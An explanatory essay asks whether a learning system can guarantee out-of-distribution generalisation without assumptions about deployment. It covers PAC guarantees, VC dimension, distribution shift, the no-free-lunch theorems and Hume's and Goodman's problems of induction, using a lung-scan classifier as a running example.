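# Can a learning system guarantee out-of-distribution generalisation without assumptions about deployment?

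## What a generalisation guarantee promises

A machine learning algorithm, or learner, takes example inputs paired with their correct outputs and returns a rule that predicts an output for any input. The learner generalises if its rule predicts well on inputs that were not among the examples. Statistical learning theory, the branch of mathematics that studies when this is possible, dates from the 1960s. *Statistical Learning Theory* (von Luxburg and Schölkopf, 2008) describes the field's motive as partly philosophical, because its founders wanted to know what allows anyone to draw valid conclusions from data. The field typically produces guarantees, which are proofs that error stays below a stated level in every case that meets stated conditions.

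Almost all the classical guarantees require new cases to come from the same source as the training examples. Arjovsky (2019), in *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, gives the example of a translation system trained on United Nations documents. New United Nations documents meet this condition, but requests from the public, which have shorter sentences and more colloquial wording, do not. Translating those requests well is out-of-distribution generalisation. Arjovsky calls that problem unsolvable without assumptions about the task, which leaves open what kind of assumption is needed and who or what could supply it.

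Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, point out that a classifier trained on lung scans from before 2019 to recognise abnormal ones may miss damage from COVID-19, because none of the training scans show it. Suppose one hospital trained such a classifier on its own scans before 2019, and other hospitals have used it since.

### The terms

The target rule f maps each input, a scan, to its correct output, which is 1 if the scan is abnormal and 0 if it is normal. The training scans come from the training distribution P, which describes how often each kind of scan turned up at the first hospital in those years. The deployment distribution Q describes the same thing for the hospitals that use the classifier later. The support of a distribution is the region of inputs to which it gives positive probability. Scans with COVID-19 damage lie in the support of Q but outside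 the support of P.

The theory also assumes that the training scans are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each is drawn from P and no draw influences another. This assumption can fail even within one hospital, since multiple scans of the same patient are not independent. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf give the example of drug discovery, where chemists choose which compounds to test, so the labelled compounds are not a random sample.

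The risk of a rule h is its expected error, that is, the probability that it gives the wrong output on a random input. The probability has to refer to some distribution, and a subscript shows which:

$$R_P(h) = \Pr_{x \sim P}[h(x) \neq f(x)], \qquad R_Q(h) = \Pr_{x \sim Q}[h(x) \neq f(x)].$$

Out-of-distribution generalisation means that R_Q is low when Q differs from P. Nobody can compute either risk from the training data, but the hospital can compute the training error, which is the fraction of training scans that the rule gets wrong.

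A rule can fit its training data perfectly and still predict poorly on new data. For example, a rule that stores every training scan with its label and answers "normal" to everything else has zero training error, but misses every abnormal scan it has not stored. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf analyse a similar rule on numbers between 0 and 1, where its true risk is one half, the same as guessing. A learner therefore needs some basis for choosing between rules that all fit the data, and that basis is its inductive bias.

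The simplest inductive bias is a restriction to a hypothesis class H, fixed before any data arrive. In the literature, H can mean either the set of rules the learner can output or a set assumed to contain the target rule f. The distinction matters because an engineer chooses which rules the learner can output, but whether f is among them depends on the lungs and scanners. Theorists call the case realizable when f belongs to H and the labels have no noise.

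### The PAC guarantee

The standard guarantee goes by the name of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. In words: there is a learner and a sample size such that, whatever the distribution P and whatever the target rule in H, training on that many i.i.d. examples from P yields, with probability at least 1 − δ, a rule whose risk under P is at most ε. The number ε covers the "approximately", and δ covers the "probably", since an unlucky sample is always possible. Let A(S) be the rule that learner A returns from a labelled sample S of m examples. Adapted from the definition that Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, give for the realizable case, the guarantee reads

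$$\exists A, m_H \;\; \forall \varepsilon, \delta \in (0,1) \;\; \forall P \;\; \forall f \in H \;\; \forall m \geq m_H(\varepsilon,\delta): \quad \Pr_{S \sim P^m}\big[R_P(A(S)) \leq \varepsilon\big] \geq 1 - \delta.$$

For a finite class the proof takes a few lines. Let the learner return any rule in H that makes no mistake on the sample. Take a rule whose risk exceeds ε. Each fresh scan from P catches it in an error with probability greater than ε, so it survives m scans with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is at most $e^{-\varepsilon m}$. There are no more than |H| such rules, so the probability that even one of them survives is at most $|H|e^{-\varepsilon m}$. This falls below δ once

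$$m \geq \frac{\ln(|H|/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

With a million candidate rules and both ε and δ at 5%, 337 scans are enough.

The same argument can fail when the hospital changes. It eliminates a bad rule when the rule makes an error on a draw from P, which happens at a rate equal to the rule's risk under P. A rule that is wrong only on scans with COVID-19 damage has zero risk under P, so no number of draws from P will eliminate it, but its risk under Q can be large.

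Most useful classes are infinite, and for them the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, replaces the size of H. A class shatters a set of inputs if its rules can produce every possible labelling of that set. The VC dimension of H is the size of the largest set that H shatters. Suppose the classifier reduces each scan to one number, such as average tissue density, and labels the scan normal when the number lies between two cut-offs. The rules are then intervals on a line. For two scans with different densities, some interval contains both, some only the first, some only the second, and some neither, so the class shatters the pair. The class cannot shatter three scans, because any interval that contains the lowest and highest densities also contains the middle one, so no rule can label the outer two normal and the middle one abnormal. The VC dimension of intervals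 is therefore 2.

For a class of VC dimension d, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David state that the sample size needed in the realizable case lies between

$$C_1\,\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon} \quad \text{and} \quad C_2\,\frac{d\log(1/\varepsilon) + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon},$$

where C₁ and C₂ are constants that do not depend on the class or on P. If the VC dimension is infinite, as it is for the class of all functions on an infinite input space, no sample size is enough; this is one form of the no-free-lunch theorems.

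### "Every distribution" and the same distribution

The PAC guarantee holds for every P. As von Luxburg and Schölkopf explain, the standard setting assumes nothing about the shape of P but does assume that P stays the same, so differing training and test distributions fall outside it. In the formula above, P appears both as the source of the sample and as the subscript of the risk, and "for every P" always refers to the same distribution in both places. A second hospital can therefore have its own PAC guarantee if it trains on its own scans, however unusual its patients, but the guarantee doesn't cover its use of a classifier trained somewhere else.

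Suppose the true cut-offs in the interval example are 10 and 80 in some unit of density, and every training scan has a density between 0 and 60. With enough scans, the learner can locate the lower cut-off to any precision. But every upper cut-off above 60 fits the training data equally well, and more scans from the same hospital do not narrow the range. If the learner settles on 65 and the later hospitals see only patients with densities between 65 and 80, it misclassifies every scan. The target rule belongs to H, the VC dimension is 2 and the supply of data is unlimited, so the usual explanations for poor generalisation do not apply.

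The problem also occurs outside medicine and in larger models. In *Hierarchical Domain Generalization*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that fits its training data on five-digit addition perfectly but fails on six-digit numbers. They say this often happens in practice, and they regard what classical theory calls generalisation as closer to interpolation.

### Ways in which deployment can differ

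Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of inputs while the target rule stays the same. Older patients or a grainier scanner at the second hospital would be examples. The COVID-19 case also belongs here, as long as the task is to tell abnormal scans from normal ones, because a lung damaged by the disease would have counted as abnormal in 2018 too. Goldwasser and colleagues cite work that found noticeable signs of the disease in many scans, so the evidence is often in the image, but no training example resembles it.

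The training data presumably included older patients, only in smaller numbers, so the shift makes rare inputs common. COVID-19, by contrast, adds inputs from outside the support of P. Work on covariate shift often assumes that the support of Q lies inside the support of P, and bounds that rely on this assumption do not apply to the new disease.

Label shift is a change in how frequent each correct output is, while the inputs within each class keep their distribution. A referral clinic might find disease in 40% of its scans where the first hospital found it in 5%. If every scan has one definite correct label, this is a special case of covariate shift, because each scan keeps its label and only the proportions change. If the classes overlap, so that similar scans can come from healthy or diseased patients, the probability of disease for a given scan changes too. By Bayes' rule, a faint shadow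 that means disease in one case out of ten at the first hospital means disease in more than half the cases at the clinic.

The remaining possibility is that the target rule itself changes. If radiologists revised their guidelines so that nodules below a certain size no longer counted as abnormal, the same scan could have a different correct label from one year to the next. Goldwasser and colleagues call this "label shift" and set it aside, though a more common name is "concept shift". Their example is a change in the law on which images are illegal.

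If the target rule f can change without limit, the training labels carry no information about the correct answers in deployment, even when the scans look exactly as before. Every guarantee against covariate shift therefore assumes that f still holds in deployment. This assumption is often reasonable, but papers tend to build it into the notation by using the same f for training and deployment.

### The order of the quantifiers

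A guarantee of generalisation could mean that one learner works for every deployment, or only that for every deployment some learner works. The second claim is true but useless. For any target rule f and deployment distribution Q, the learner that ignores its data and outputs f succeeds, but choosing that learner requires already knowing f. The first claim is much stronger because the learner must be chosen before anyone knows f or Q, which is the situation a hospital is in. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David use this distinction in their account of the no-free-lunch theorem, under which every learner fails on some distribution where another learner succeeds.

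An intermediate promise is that for each Q there is a learner, designed with knowledge of Q, that works for every f in H. The designer knows what scans to expect but not their correct labels. This promise is weaker than having one learner that works for every Q, but it is not trivial, because f is still unknown.

The PAC guarantee also fixes the sample size before P, so a hospital can work out how many scans it needs without knowing anything about its patients. *A Theory of Universal Learning* (Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues, 2020) studies a weaker guarantee, in which a single learner must succeed for every realizable P but the speed at which its error falls may depend on P. Under mild conditions, even the class of all measurable functions, which has no PAC guarantee on an infinite input space, has a learner whose expected error goes to zero for every realizable P. However, the error can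 fall arbitrarily slowly, so a hospital would know that its classifier will eventually be good but couldn't know in advance when it would be good enough to use. Like the PAC guarantee, this weaker guarantee applies only to P.

Yang and colleagues extend the same analysis to inputs outside the training region. They drop probabilities and let labelled regions of the input space arrive in a fixed order, which they call a domain hierarchy. For example, hospitals might release all their labelled scans one after another. They ask how many hospitals the learner must see before it has the target rule exactly, for all scans everywhere. If the number may depend on both the target rule and the order, a suitable learner exists exactly when H is countable, meaning that its rules can be put in a numbered list. If the number may depend on the order but must work for every target rule in H, then H must be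 finite. If the number must be fixed before the order is known, the requirement is much harder to meet, and the no-free-lunch results apply.

### What a guarantee may assume

Any guarantee for Q ≠ P must rely on at least one of three kinds of information. The first is facts about the target rule, for instance that f is an interval, or that f does not depend on which scanner took the picture. The second is facts about the deployment inputs, for instance that every kind of scan that occurs under Q also occurs under P. The third is information that the learner receives after training, such as a batch of unlabelled scans from the new hospital, or a radiologist's verdict on each case after the classifier has made its prediction.

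Real theorems combine these. Goldwasser and colleagues allow P and Q to be arbitrary, so they assume nothing about the deployment inputs, but they require f to stay the same and to belong to a known class of finite VC dimension. Their learner also receives unlabelled inputs from Q before it finishes, so its final rule can depend on Q. They relax the definition of success by letting the learner decline to answer on some inputs, and they use a simple case to show why this is necessary. If P puts all its weight on a single input, no learner that must answer everywhere can guarantee few errors on the rest.

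Whether a learner can have a guarantee "without assumptions about deployment" depends on which of these count as assumptions about deployment. On a narrow reading, only facts about Q count, and such a guarantee is sometimes possible. Suppose the task is to calibrate the scanner, and its reading is known to be a noise-free, straight-line function of true density. Two measurements at different densities determine the line, and the resulting rule has zero error under every Q.

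A critic will reply that "the response is a straight line over the whole range" is a claim about densities nobody has measured, and that it is also a claim about deployment if the next hospital's patients have those densities. On this broader reading, the calibration guarantee depends on the kind of assumption it was supposed to avoid. Building a learner that can output only straight lines does not settle the dispute, since the scanner's response may still bend. It is harder to say whether using information received after training counts as making an assumption about deployment. A hospital that sends its radiologists' verdicts back to the classifier assumes nothing about its patients, but it commits to finding out the correct answer for every scan, including those the classifier got wrong.

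## No-free-lunch theorems: why data alone guarantee nothing

The case for an unqualified no rests on the no-free-lunch theorems, impossibility results mostly from the 1990s. They limit what a learner can achieve from its training data without assumptions about the target rule. Some average a learner's error over every possible target rule, and others show that there is a rule on which it does badly.

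### Eight bowls of oatmeal

*The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates the averaging argument with bowls of oatmeal. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and reeking or not, which makes 2³ = 8 kinds of bowl. A target rule labels each kind tasty or not tasty, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible target rules.

Suppose the training data contain six of the eight kinds of bowl, none of them tasty. Only four of the 256 rules fit these data, one for each way of labelling the other two kinds. A learner has to choose one of the four. The table shows the error on the two unseen kinds for a learner that predicts neither is tasty and for one that predicts both are.

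| True verdicts on the two unseen bowls | Learner predicts "not tasty" for both | Learner predicts "tasty" for both |
|---|---|---|
| not tasty, not tasty | 0 | 1 |
| not tasty, tasty | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| tasty, not tasty | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| tasty, tasty | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1/2 | 1/2 |

A learner that predicts one of each also averages an error of 1/2. The six observed bowls can be labelled in 64 ways, and each labelling leaves four possible rules, so the same count applies whatever the observed labels are. Every learner therefore averages an error of 1/2 on the unseen bowls over all 256 rules.

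Sterkenburg and Grünwald also extend the example to repeated guesses. Each morning, someone guesses whether the day's oatmeal will be tasty, then eats it and finds out. Over three days there are eight possible histories and 2⁷ = 128 rules for guessing from past results. Each rule makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three, two mistakes in three, and three mistakes in one. Finding out the answer each day does not improve a rule's average accuracy across the eight histories, because whatever has happened so far, the next bowl is tasty in half of the possible continuations.

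### The average over all target rules

David Wolpert proved the general result in a series of papers, and Schaffer published a version in 1994 as a "conservation law for generalization performance". Both measured off-training-set error, which is the error on inputs that do not occur in the training sample. Write $R_{P \setminus S}(h)$ for the probability that rule h is wrong on an input from P, given that the input is not in the sample S. For a finite set of inputs, labels without noise and a sample too small to contain every input that P can produce, the result is

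$$\mathbb{E}_{f \sim U}\;\mathbb{E}_{S \sim P^m}\big[R_{P \setminus S}(A(S))\big] = \tfrac{1}{2} \quad \text{for every learner } A \text{ and every } P,$$

where U is the uniform distribution over all target rules. Wolpert and Schaffer also allowed noisy labels, and the average is still one half.

The proof uses the fact that drawing f uniformly is equivalent to flipping a separate fair coin for each input's label. The sample reveals the labels of the inputs it contains, but every other label is independent of all the information the learner has. Any prediction the learner makes for an unseen input is therefore wrong with probability 1/2.

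Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, applied this to cross-validation, the usual way of choosing between learners. Cross-validation trains each candidate on part of the data and keeps the one with the lowest error on the rest, while anti-cross-validation keeps the one with the highest error. Loosely speaking, each method outperforms the other on the same number of target rules.

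The result depends on scoring each answer as either right or wrong. Wolpert (1995) pointed out that with other measures, such as squared error, some learners have an advantage before seeing any data. If a fair coin flip sets each label to 0 or 1, a learner that always answers 1/2 has a squared error of 1/4, while one that always answers 0 averages 1/2. But the first learner gains this advantage by hedging and has learned nothing about f.

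Some critics object to off-training-set error because the standard theory measures risk over all inputs, including those in the sample. In ordinary learning the choice often makes little difference. Sterkenburg and Grünwald give an example with 40 binary features and all inputs equally likely, where the two expected errors differ by less than about one in a million for up to a million training examples. For out-of-distribution generalisation, excluding the training inputs is arguably the natural choice, because it amounts to a deployment distribution that shares no inputs with the training sample. The hospital faces this situation when scans with COVID-19 damage arrive.

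### The worst case

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove a version without any average over target rules. Take any learner A for tasks with two labels, and any sample size m smaller than half the number of possible inputs. Then there are a distribution P and a target rule f for which

$$\Pr_{S \sim P^m}\big[R_P(A(S)) \geq \tfrac{1}{8}\big] \geq \tfrac{1}{7}.$$

On the same P and f, the learner that always outputs f has zero error. *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning* (Hirata, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof of the theorem. The condition on the sample size m is rarely restrictive in practice. Forty yes-or-no features allow 2⁴⁰ inputs, about 1.1 trillion, so the theorem covers every sample with fewer than half that many examples, about 550 billion.

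Harvey (2018), in *Machine Learning Theory*, gives a half-page proof of a no-free-lunch theorem. Let P be the uniform distribution over 2m inputs, each labelled by a fair coin flip. A sample of size m contains at most half of these inputs, so a fresh draw from P is missing from the sample with probability at least 1/2. On a missing input, the learner is wrong with probability 1/2. Its expected error, averaged over the coin flips, is therefore at least 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.

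Since the average expected error is at least 1/4, some labelling f must have an expected error of at least 1/4. With the labels fixed to f, let p be the probability that the error is at least 1/8. The error is never more than 1, so its expected value is at most p + (1 − p)/8. Since the expected value is at least 1/4, p must be at least 1/7.

The constants are this small because the domain is only twice the size of the sample. If there are k times as many inputs as training examples, a new input is missing from the sample with probability at least 1 − 1/k, and the lower bound on expected error rises to 1/2 − 1/(2k), or 0.495 for k = 100. MLweb's online tutorial *No free lunch theorems* states the limiting form, that for every learner and every sample size, some noise-free distribution keeps the expected error arbitrarily close to 1/2.

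Restricting the target rule helps only if the restriction is tight enough. Sutherland (2024), in *Lower Bounds; No Free Lunch*, applies the same proof to f restricted to a hypothesis class H. If H shatters some set of 2m inputs, every outcome of the coin flips on that set matches some rule in H, so the proof still holds. A class of infinite VC dimension therefore has no PAC guarantee. For a class of finite VC dimension d ≥ 2 and a sample of size m > d/2, Sutherland proves that every learner has an error above (d − 1)/(32m) on some target rule in H and some P, with probability above 1/100. This lower bound shrinks as m grows, so it becomes negligible with enough data.

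Assumptions about the inputs can also weaken the theorem, because the hard distribution in its proof spreads probability evenly over many inputs. *Overfitting has a limitation* (2025) makes this precise with Rényi entropy, a measure of how evenly a distribution is spread. Requiring P to have low Rényi entropy excludes the uniform distribution, so the original theorem no longer holds. The paper proves an adjusted version for this case. For example, if nearly all patients produced one of fifty possible scans, a system could do well by memorising those fifty.

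### Training and deployment from the same source

In the worst-case theorem, the training sample and the test cases come from the same distribution. The new cases come from the same hospital, with the same patients and scanner, and the learner still fails. A guarantee for every f, every P and every Q would include a guarantee for Q = P, which the theorem shows is impossible. So the answer to the question in its most general form is no, even without any shift.

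With a shift, the result also holds without the condition on sample size. Suppose P never produces certain inputs, Q produces only those inputs, and coin flips again determine the labels. The labels in Q's region are then independent of the sample, so the expected risk under Q is exactly 1/2 for every m. Therefore, at least one f must give an expected risk of at least 1/2.

A finite VC dimension is not enough to guarantee low error under Q either, as the interval classifier showed. Sutherland's lower bound for intervals is only 1/(32m), but it applies to error under P. A restriction on f can be strong enough to guarantee low error under P and still be too weak to do so under Q.

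### Are all learning algorithms equivalent?

Wolpert summed up his result by saying that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. This claim is far stronger than the worst-case theorem, and it depends on the uniform distribution U.

Under U, two scans that differ in a single pixel are equally likely to have the same label or opposite labels. After seven kinds of oatmeal have turned out not tasty, the eighth is still equally likely to be tasty or not. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite Rao and colleagues, who observed in 1995 that a uniform distribution over target rules defines a random universe in which learning is impossible. It is unsurprising that all learners do equally well in such a universe. Other distributions also produce equal averages, but only if they keep a certain symmetry, so the same objection applies to them.

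The same thing happens to a Bayesian who tries to avoid favouring any function. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) considers a Bayesian who starts by giving every possible function the same probability, then updates those probabilities as data arrive. This starting point makes the labels of different inputs independent, so no amount of data changes the prediction for an input outside the sample. Treating all functions equally therefore amounts to a strong belief that the examples have nothing to do with the remaining cases.

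Wolpert anticipated the objection and replied that a non-uniform distribution could just as well favour learner A as learner B, and that over all possible distributions the advantages cancel. Anyone who claims that a learner does better than chance must therefore show that the true distribution favours it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that averaging over distributions repeats the problem, since that average needs a weighting too. They also deny that the burden of proof lies with Wolpert's critics. Some of those critics accepted it and argued that the real world has strong regularities, which they then had to prove. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think they should have asked Wolpert to justify the uniform distribution, or any objective probability distribution over target rules. It isn't clear what such probabilities would be chances of.

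This criticism seems right, but it matters less for guarantees than one might expect. Wolpert wrote that he was not claiming that algorithms are equivalent in practice. His earlier paper, *On the Connection between In-sample Testing and Generalization Error*, made the narrower point that anyone who uses a learner in the real world implicitly assumes something about the physical universe. The worst-case theorem supports that point without assigning probabilities to target rules. Its proof uses coin flips only to find a bad f, which is itself an ordinary function. Since a guarantee has to hold in every case that meets its conditions, one such f breaks a guarantee that has no conditions on f.

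Sterkenburg and Grünwald keep the weaker claim that every learner that takes only data does badly in some situation where another such learner does well. They cite related results by Gordon Belot and Hilary Putnam about predicting sequences.

### Learners that succeed in the end

For the class of all measurable functions, Bousquet and colleagues constructed a learner that eventually succeeds on every realizable P, which may seem to contradict the worst-case theorem. This property is a form of universal consistency, meaning that for every P, a learner's risk approaches the lowest achievable level as the sample grows.

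This does not contradict the worst-case theorem, because the sample size that such a learner needs may depend on P, whereas the theorem fixes the sample size m before the distribution is chosen. As Sutherland notes, the hard distribution depends on both m and the learner, so there need not be a single distribution on which the learner keeps failing as m grows.

Suppose a learner takes whole numbers as inputs, memorises every labelled number in its sample and answers 0 for all others. Let the input distribution P be uniform on 200 numbers, with labels fixed by coin flips. After 100 draws, about 61% of the numbers are still missing from the sample, and the expected error is about 30%. After 2,000 draws, only about 0.004% are missing. But if P is uniform on 4,000 numbers, 2,000 draws again leave about 61% missing. The learner's expected error approaches zero for every P on the whole numbers,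 but no sample size is enough to make it small for all of them at once. The learner also answers 0 for any number that P never produces, however long it trains.

### Learners that take a model as well as data

Learning theory recommends some methods over others, which is puzzling if no learner has an advantage without assumptions. Sterkenburg and Grünwald's explanation is that the theorems concern data-only learners, which are functions from a sample to a rule. Many standard methods are instead model-dependent, meaning that they need both a sample and a model that expresses the user's assumptions.

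Empirical risk minimisation is the plainest case. Given a sample S and a hypothesis class H, it returns a rule in H with the fewest errors on S. For a finite H and i.i.d. data from any P,

$$\mathbb{E}_{S \sim P^m}\big[R_P(A_{\mathrm{ERM}}(S, H))\big] \leq \min_{h \in H} R_P(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln |H|}{2m}}.$$

With a million candidate rules and 10,000 examples, the last term is about 0.026, so the learner's expected error is at most 2.6 percentage points above that of the best rule in H. This holds even if H does not contain f, though the best rule may then be poor. The same mathematics shows that a method that returns the rule with the most errors on the sample has an expected error within 2.6 points of that of the worst rule in H. Sterkenburg and Grünwald therefore find it absurd to call the two methods equally justified.

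They treat cross-validation in the same way, with the list of candidate learners as the model. In a simple version, each candidate trains on half of the data and the other half is used to choose between them. With K candidates and n examples, the expected risk of the winner exceeds that of the best candidate by at most $\sqrt{\ln K / n}$. Anti-cross-validation comes correspondingly close to the worst candidate. A Bayesian learner also fits the description, since it needs a prior. Anyone who holds the beliefs in the prior must expect the resulting predictions to be the best available.

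These bounds hold for every target rule, so they must also hold on average under U, where Wolpert proved that all learners perform equally well. The two results are compatible because under U no rule in the class is likely to do much better than chance. Suppose all 2⁴⁰ inputs from the earlier example are equally likely, and coin flips decide the labels. Any rule chosen in advance is then wrong on very nearly half of the inputs. Even the best of a million such rules will typically beat 1/2 by only a few millionths, and the worst will fall short of 1/2 by no more than that. A learner that approaches the best rule will therefore have almost the same error rate as one that approaches the worst.

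Wolpert also concluded that a low training error, a small VC dimension and a large training set are not enough to infer that the off-training-set error is probably low. This is compatible with the PAC guarantee, which limits how often a bad rule fits the training data. Take a class of 1,000 rules and 20 different inputs, with all labels set by coin flips. The chance that any of the rules fits all 20 labels is at most 1,000/2²⁰, or about 0.1%. But if one does, the labels of the remaining inputs are still coin flips, so the rule will be wrong on about half of them. To infer that a rule that fits the data is probably good, one also needs some reason to think that H contained a good rule to begin with.

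The division between data and model does not suit every learner. Sterkenburg and Grünwald mention the nearest-neighbour method, which labels an input by copying its closest training examples and has no obvious hypothesis class. Deep learning is a harder case because a large neural network can represent almost any continuous function, so its hypothesis class expresses hardly any assumption. Many settings of its weights fit the training data perfectly, and which one it ends up with depends on the training procedure, stochastic gradient descent. This procedure adjusts the weights in small steps and tends towards solutions that are simple in some sense, but nobody wrote this preference down as a model. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) argues that the preference is a special and substantive assumption about which rules are good, and that the classical theory does not justify it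 as a general principle of method.

### Whether the model fits the deployment

A justification relative to H shows that the hospital has used H well, but not whether H was a good choice. Sterkenburg (2024), in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, argues that a simpler class, meaning one with a lower VC dimension, has the advantage of stronger guarantees. But a simple class may contain no rule with low error, and only prior knowledge of the task can help avoid this.

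Sutherland points out that VC dimension cannot identify the right class either. For any class, reversing the output of every rule on any fixed set of inputs gives a new class with the same VC dimension.

In the hospital example, every training scan had a density between 0 and 60. Let H be the class of intervals, and let H′ contain the same rules with every label above 60 reversed. Each rule in H has a partner in H′ that agrees with it on every training scan and disagrees with it on every scan above 60. Both classes have VC dimension 2, and empirical risk minimisation has the same guarantee under P with either. If it selects partner rules from the two classes, they will give opposite labels to every patient with a density between 65 and 80, so exactly one of them will be right about each patient.

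Neither holding back some scans for validation nor cross-validation would help to choose between H and H′, because the held-back scans also come from P. Cross-validation finds a candidate with nearly the lowest risk under P, but that candidate may have the highest risk under Q. Sterkenburg and Grünwald state that the guarantees for empirical risk minimisation assume i.i.d. data. They say this assumption can be relaxed to a form of stationarity, meaning roughly that the source of the data does not change over time, but not much further.

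Most people would reject H′, since nothing about lungs suggests that the labels should reverse at 60. That reason is sensible, but it is a belief about the target rule where the hospital has no data, so the hospital must assume it. If asked to justify it, the engineers may cite what physiologists have found about lung tissue in other patients, but that requires another inductive step. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that this regress has no obvious end. They add that it soon stops being about machine learning, because the assumptions a few steps back did not come from a learning algorithm, and becomes the general problem of induction that David Hume raised in the eighteenth century.

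## The empiricist view: regularity is learned from experience

Empiricists hold that knowledge comes from experience. An empiricist at the hospital might say that nobody has to assume the labels don't reverse above a density of 60, because people have learned from long experience how bodies behave. David Hume, an empiricist himself, agreed that people learn such things from experience, but he argued that no reasoning can show that what they have learned will hold in new cases.

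### Hume's argument

In *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, a section of his 1748 *Enquiry*, Hume notes that bread has nourished him in the past and that he expects the next loaf of the same colour and consistency to do so too. But his experience covers only the loaves he has eaten, and the next one may resemble them only in appearance. Hume grants that everyone makes this inference and is willing to call it just, but he asks what argument leads from the past loaves to the next one.

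Hume recognises two kinds of argument. A demonstrative argument, such as a proof in geometry, shows that denying its conclusion would be a contradiction. But supposing that nature changes its course involves no contradiction. Hume can imagine something that falls from the clouds and looks like snow, yet tastes of salt or feels like fire. Sterkenburg and Grünwald read the no-free-lunch theorems as versions of this part of the argument, because the theorems show that every learner does badly in some possible situations. They add that supposing induction will probably fail is not contradictory either, so a guarantee that allows for a small chance of failure is no easier to prove from logic alone.

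The other kind of argument appeals to experience, and Hume says it is circular. The argument is that nature has been regular so far, so it will probably stay regular. But in his view, every argument from experience already supposes that the future will resemble the past.

Hume also asks why people trust a hundred trials more than one, when each of the hundred is just like the first. He found no reasoning that explained the difference, but statistical learning theory now provides some. If more than 5% of loaves failed to nourish, one random loaf could easily still nourish, but the chance that a hundred random loaves would all do so is below 0.6%. However, this calculation applies to future loaves only if they come from the same source as the hundred, which is the assumption Hume was asking about.

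In *Sceptical Solution of these Doubts*, Hume says the expectation comes from custom. After seeing flame and heat together many times, the mind expects heat when it sees flame. Hume calls this an instinct and thinks it safer than reasoning, which is slow, prone to error and absent in early infancy. He describes a "pre-established harmony" between people's expectations and the course of nature. Custom explains why people expect the next loaf to nourish them, but it gives them no reason to think that it will. Hume says that he is quite satisfied as an agent, but that as a philosopher he wants to know what the expectation is founded on.

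### Green and grue

Hume worries that the hidden nature of bread might change while its appearance stays the same. In the hospital example, this would be a change in the target rule, and guarantees against covariate shift assume that the target rule doesn't change. In the 1950s the philosopher Nelson Goodman raised a similar problem that can arise even when the target rule stays fixed.

Suppose that every emerald examined before some future date t is green. Goodman called an object "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before t, or if it is blue and nobody does. All the emeralds examined so far are therefore both green and grue. This gives two rules for predicting an emerald's colour, if the date of its first examination counts as part of the input:

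| First examined | "All emeralds are green" | "All emeralds are grue" |
|---|---|---|
| Before t | green | green |
| At t or later | green | blue |

The agreement set of two rules is the set of inputs on which they give the same output. Here it contains every emerald first examined before t, so training examples from that period cannot distinguish the rules, however many there are. If deployment starts at t, the rules disagree about every new emerald. The class H′, which reversed the hospital's labels above a density of 60, has the same structure, with density in place of the date.

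Logic alone gives no reason to prefer "green" to "grue", although "grue" may seem artificial because its definition mentions a date. Goodman showed this with a companion term, "bleen", for things that are blue if examined before t and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue if examined before t and bleen otherwise, so defining either vocabulary in terms of the other requires a date.

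This is also a problem for anyone who grants Hume's missing premise that the future will resemble the past. The next emerald will resemble earlier ones in being green if it is green, and in being grue if it is blue, so the premise doesn't help until someone says which resemblances count. Sterkenburg and Grünwald report Goodman's point that even being assured induction is justified would not tell anyone how to do it.

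Goodman's remedy was to prefer terms that people have often used in past predictions. "Green" has a long record of such use and "grue" has none, but that record also comes entirely from before t.

### Learning the bias from experience

A modern empiricist can reply that the preference for "green" was itself learned. Quine (1969), in *Natural Kinds*, links Goodman's puzzle to an "innate flair" for natural kinds, groups of things that belong together in nature. The encyclopedia article *Natural kind* quotes his argument that some standard of similarity has to be innate. An animal rewarded for responding to a red circle will respond more readily to a pink ellipse than to a blue triangle. If all stimuli seemed equally alike, no habit could form. Hume's custom depends on such a standard too, since the mind has to treat the new loaf as similar to the old ones.

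In a passage reproduced in Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes* (2012), Quine says that natural selection presumably produced this sense of similarity, to the extent that it fits the regularities of nature. Individuals then revise it as they mature, and science eventually replaces it with its own standards. On this account, Hume's harmony between mind and nature has a natural cause.

In *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines*, Buckner (2023) defends a moderate empiricism on which a mind or machine can start with general learning capacities but needs no innate theories or concepts. He disputes the psychologist Gary Marcus's description of empiricism. Marcus treats cognition as a function of algorithms, formats for representing information, innate knowledge and experience, and his empiricist sets innate knowledge and formats to zero, keeps the algorithms extremely simple and leaves the rest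 to experience. Buckner replies that a mind with no structure would learn as little as a slab of stone, and that nearly all influential empiricists knew this. He cites Quine's remark that even the behaviourists, who tried to explain behaviour through conditioning, relied heavily on innate mechanisms. They had to assume biological needs, senses, reflexes and biases of attention before any conditioning could begin.

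Buckner proposes to investigate the old dispute by experiment. Engineers would build some systems with innate abstract knowledge and others with only general capacities to learn it, then compare them on a range of important tasks. The results could show where useful knowledge comes from, but a good score on those tasks would not guarantee success on others.

Muhlstein (2020), in *The Relativity of Induction*, extends the idea to the people who build the systems. He treats evolution, human culture and scientific research as parts of a single learning system, each of which inherits beliefs and updates them. Researchers choose a network's structure and training procedure based partly on earlier experiments. An engineer who restricts the hospital's classifier to intervals may likewise be passing on what others have learned about lungs.

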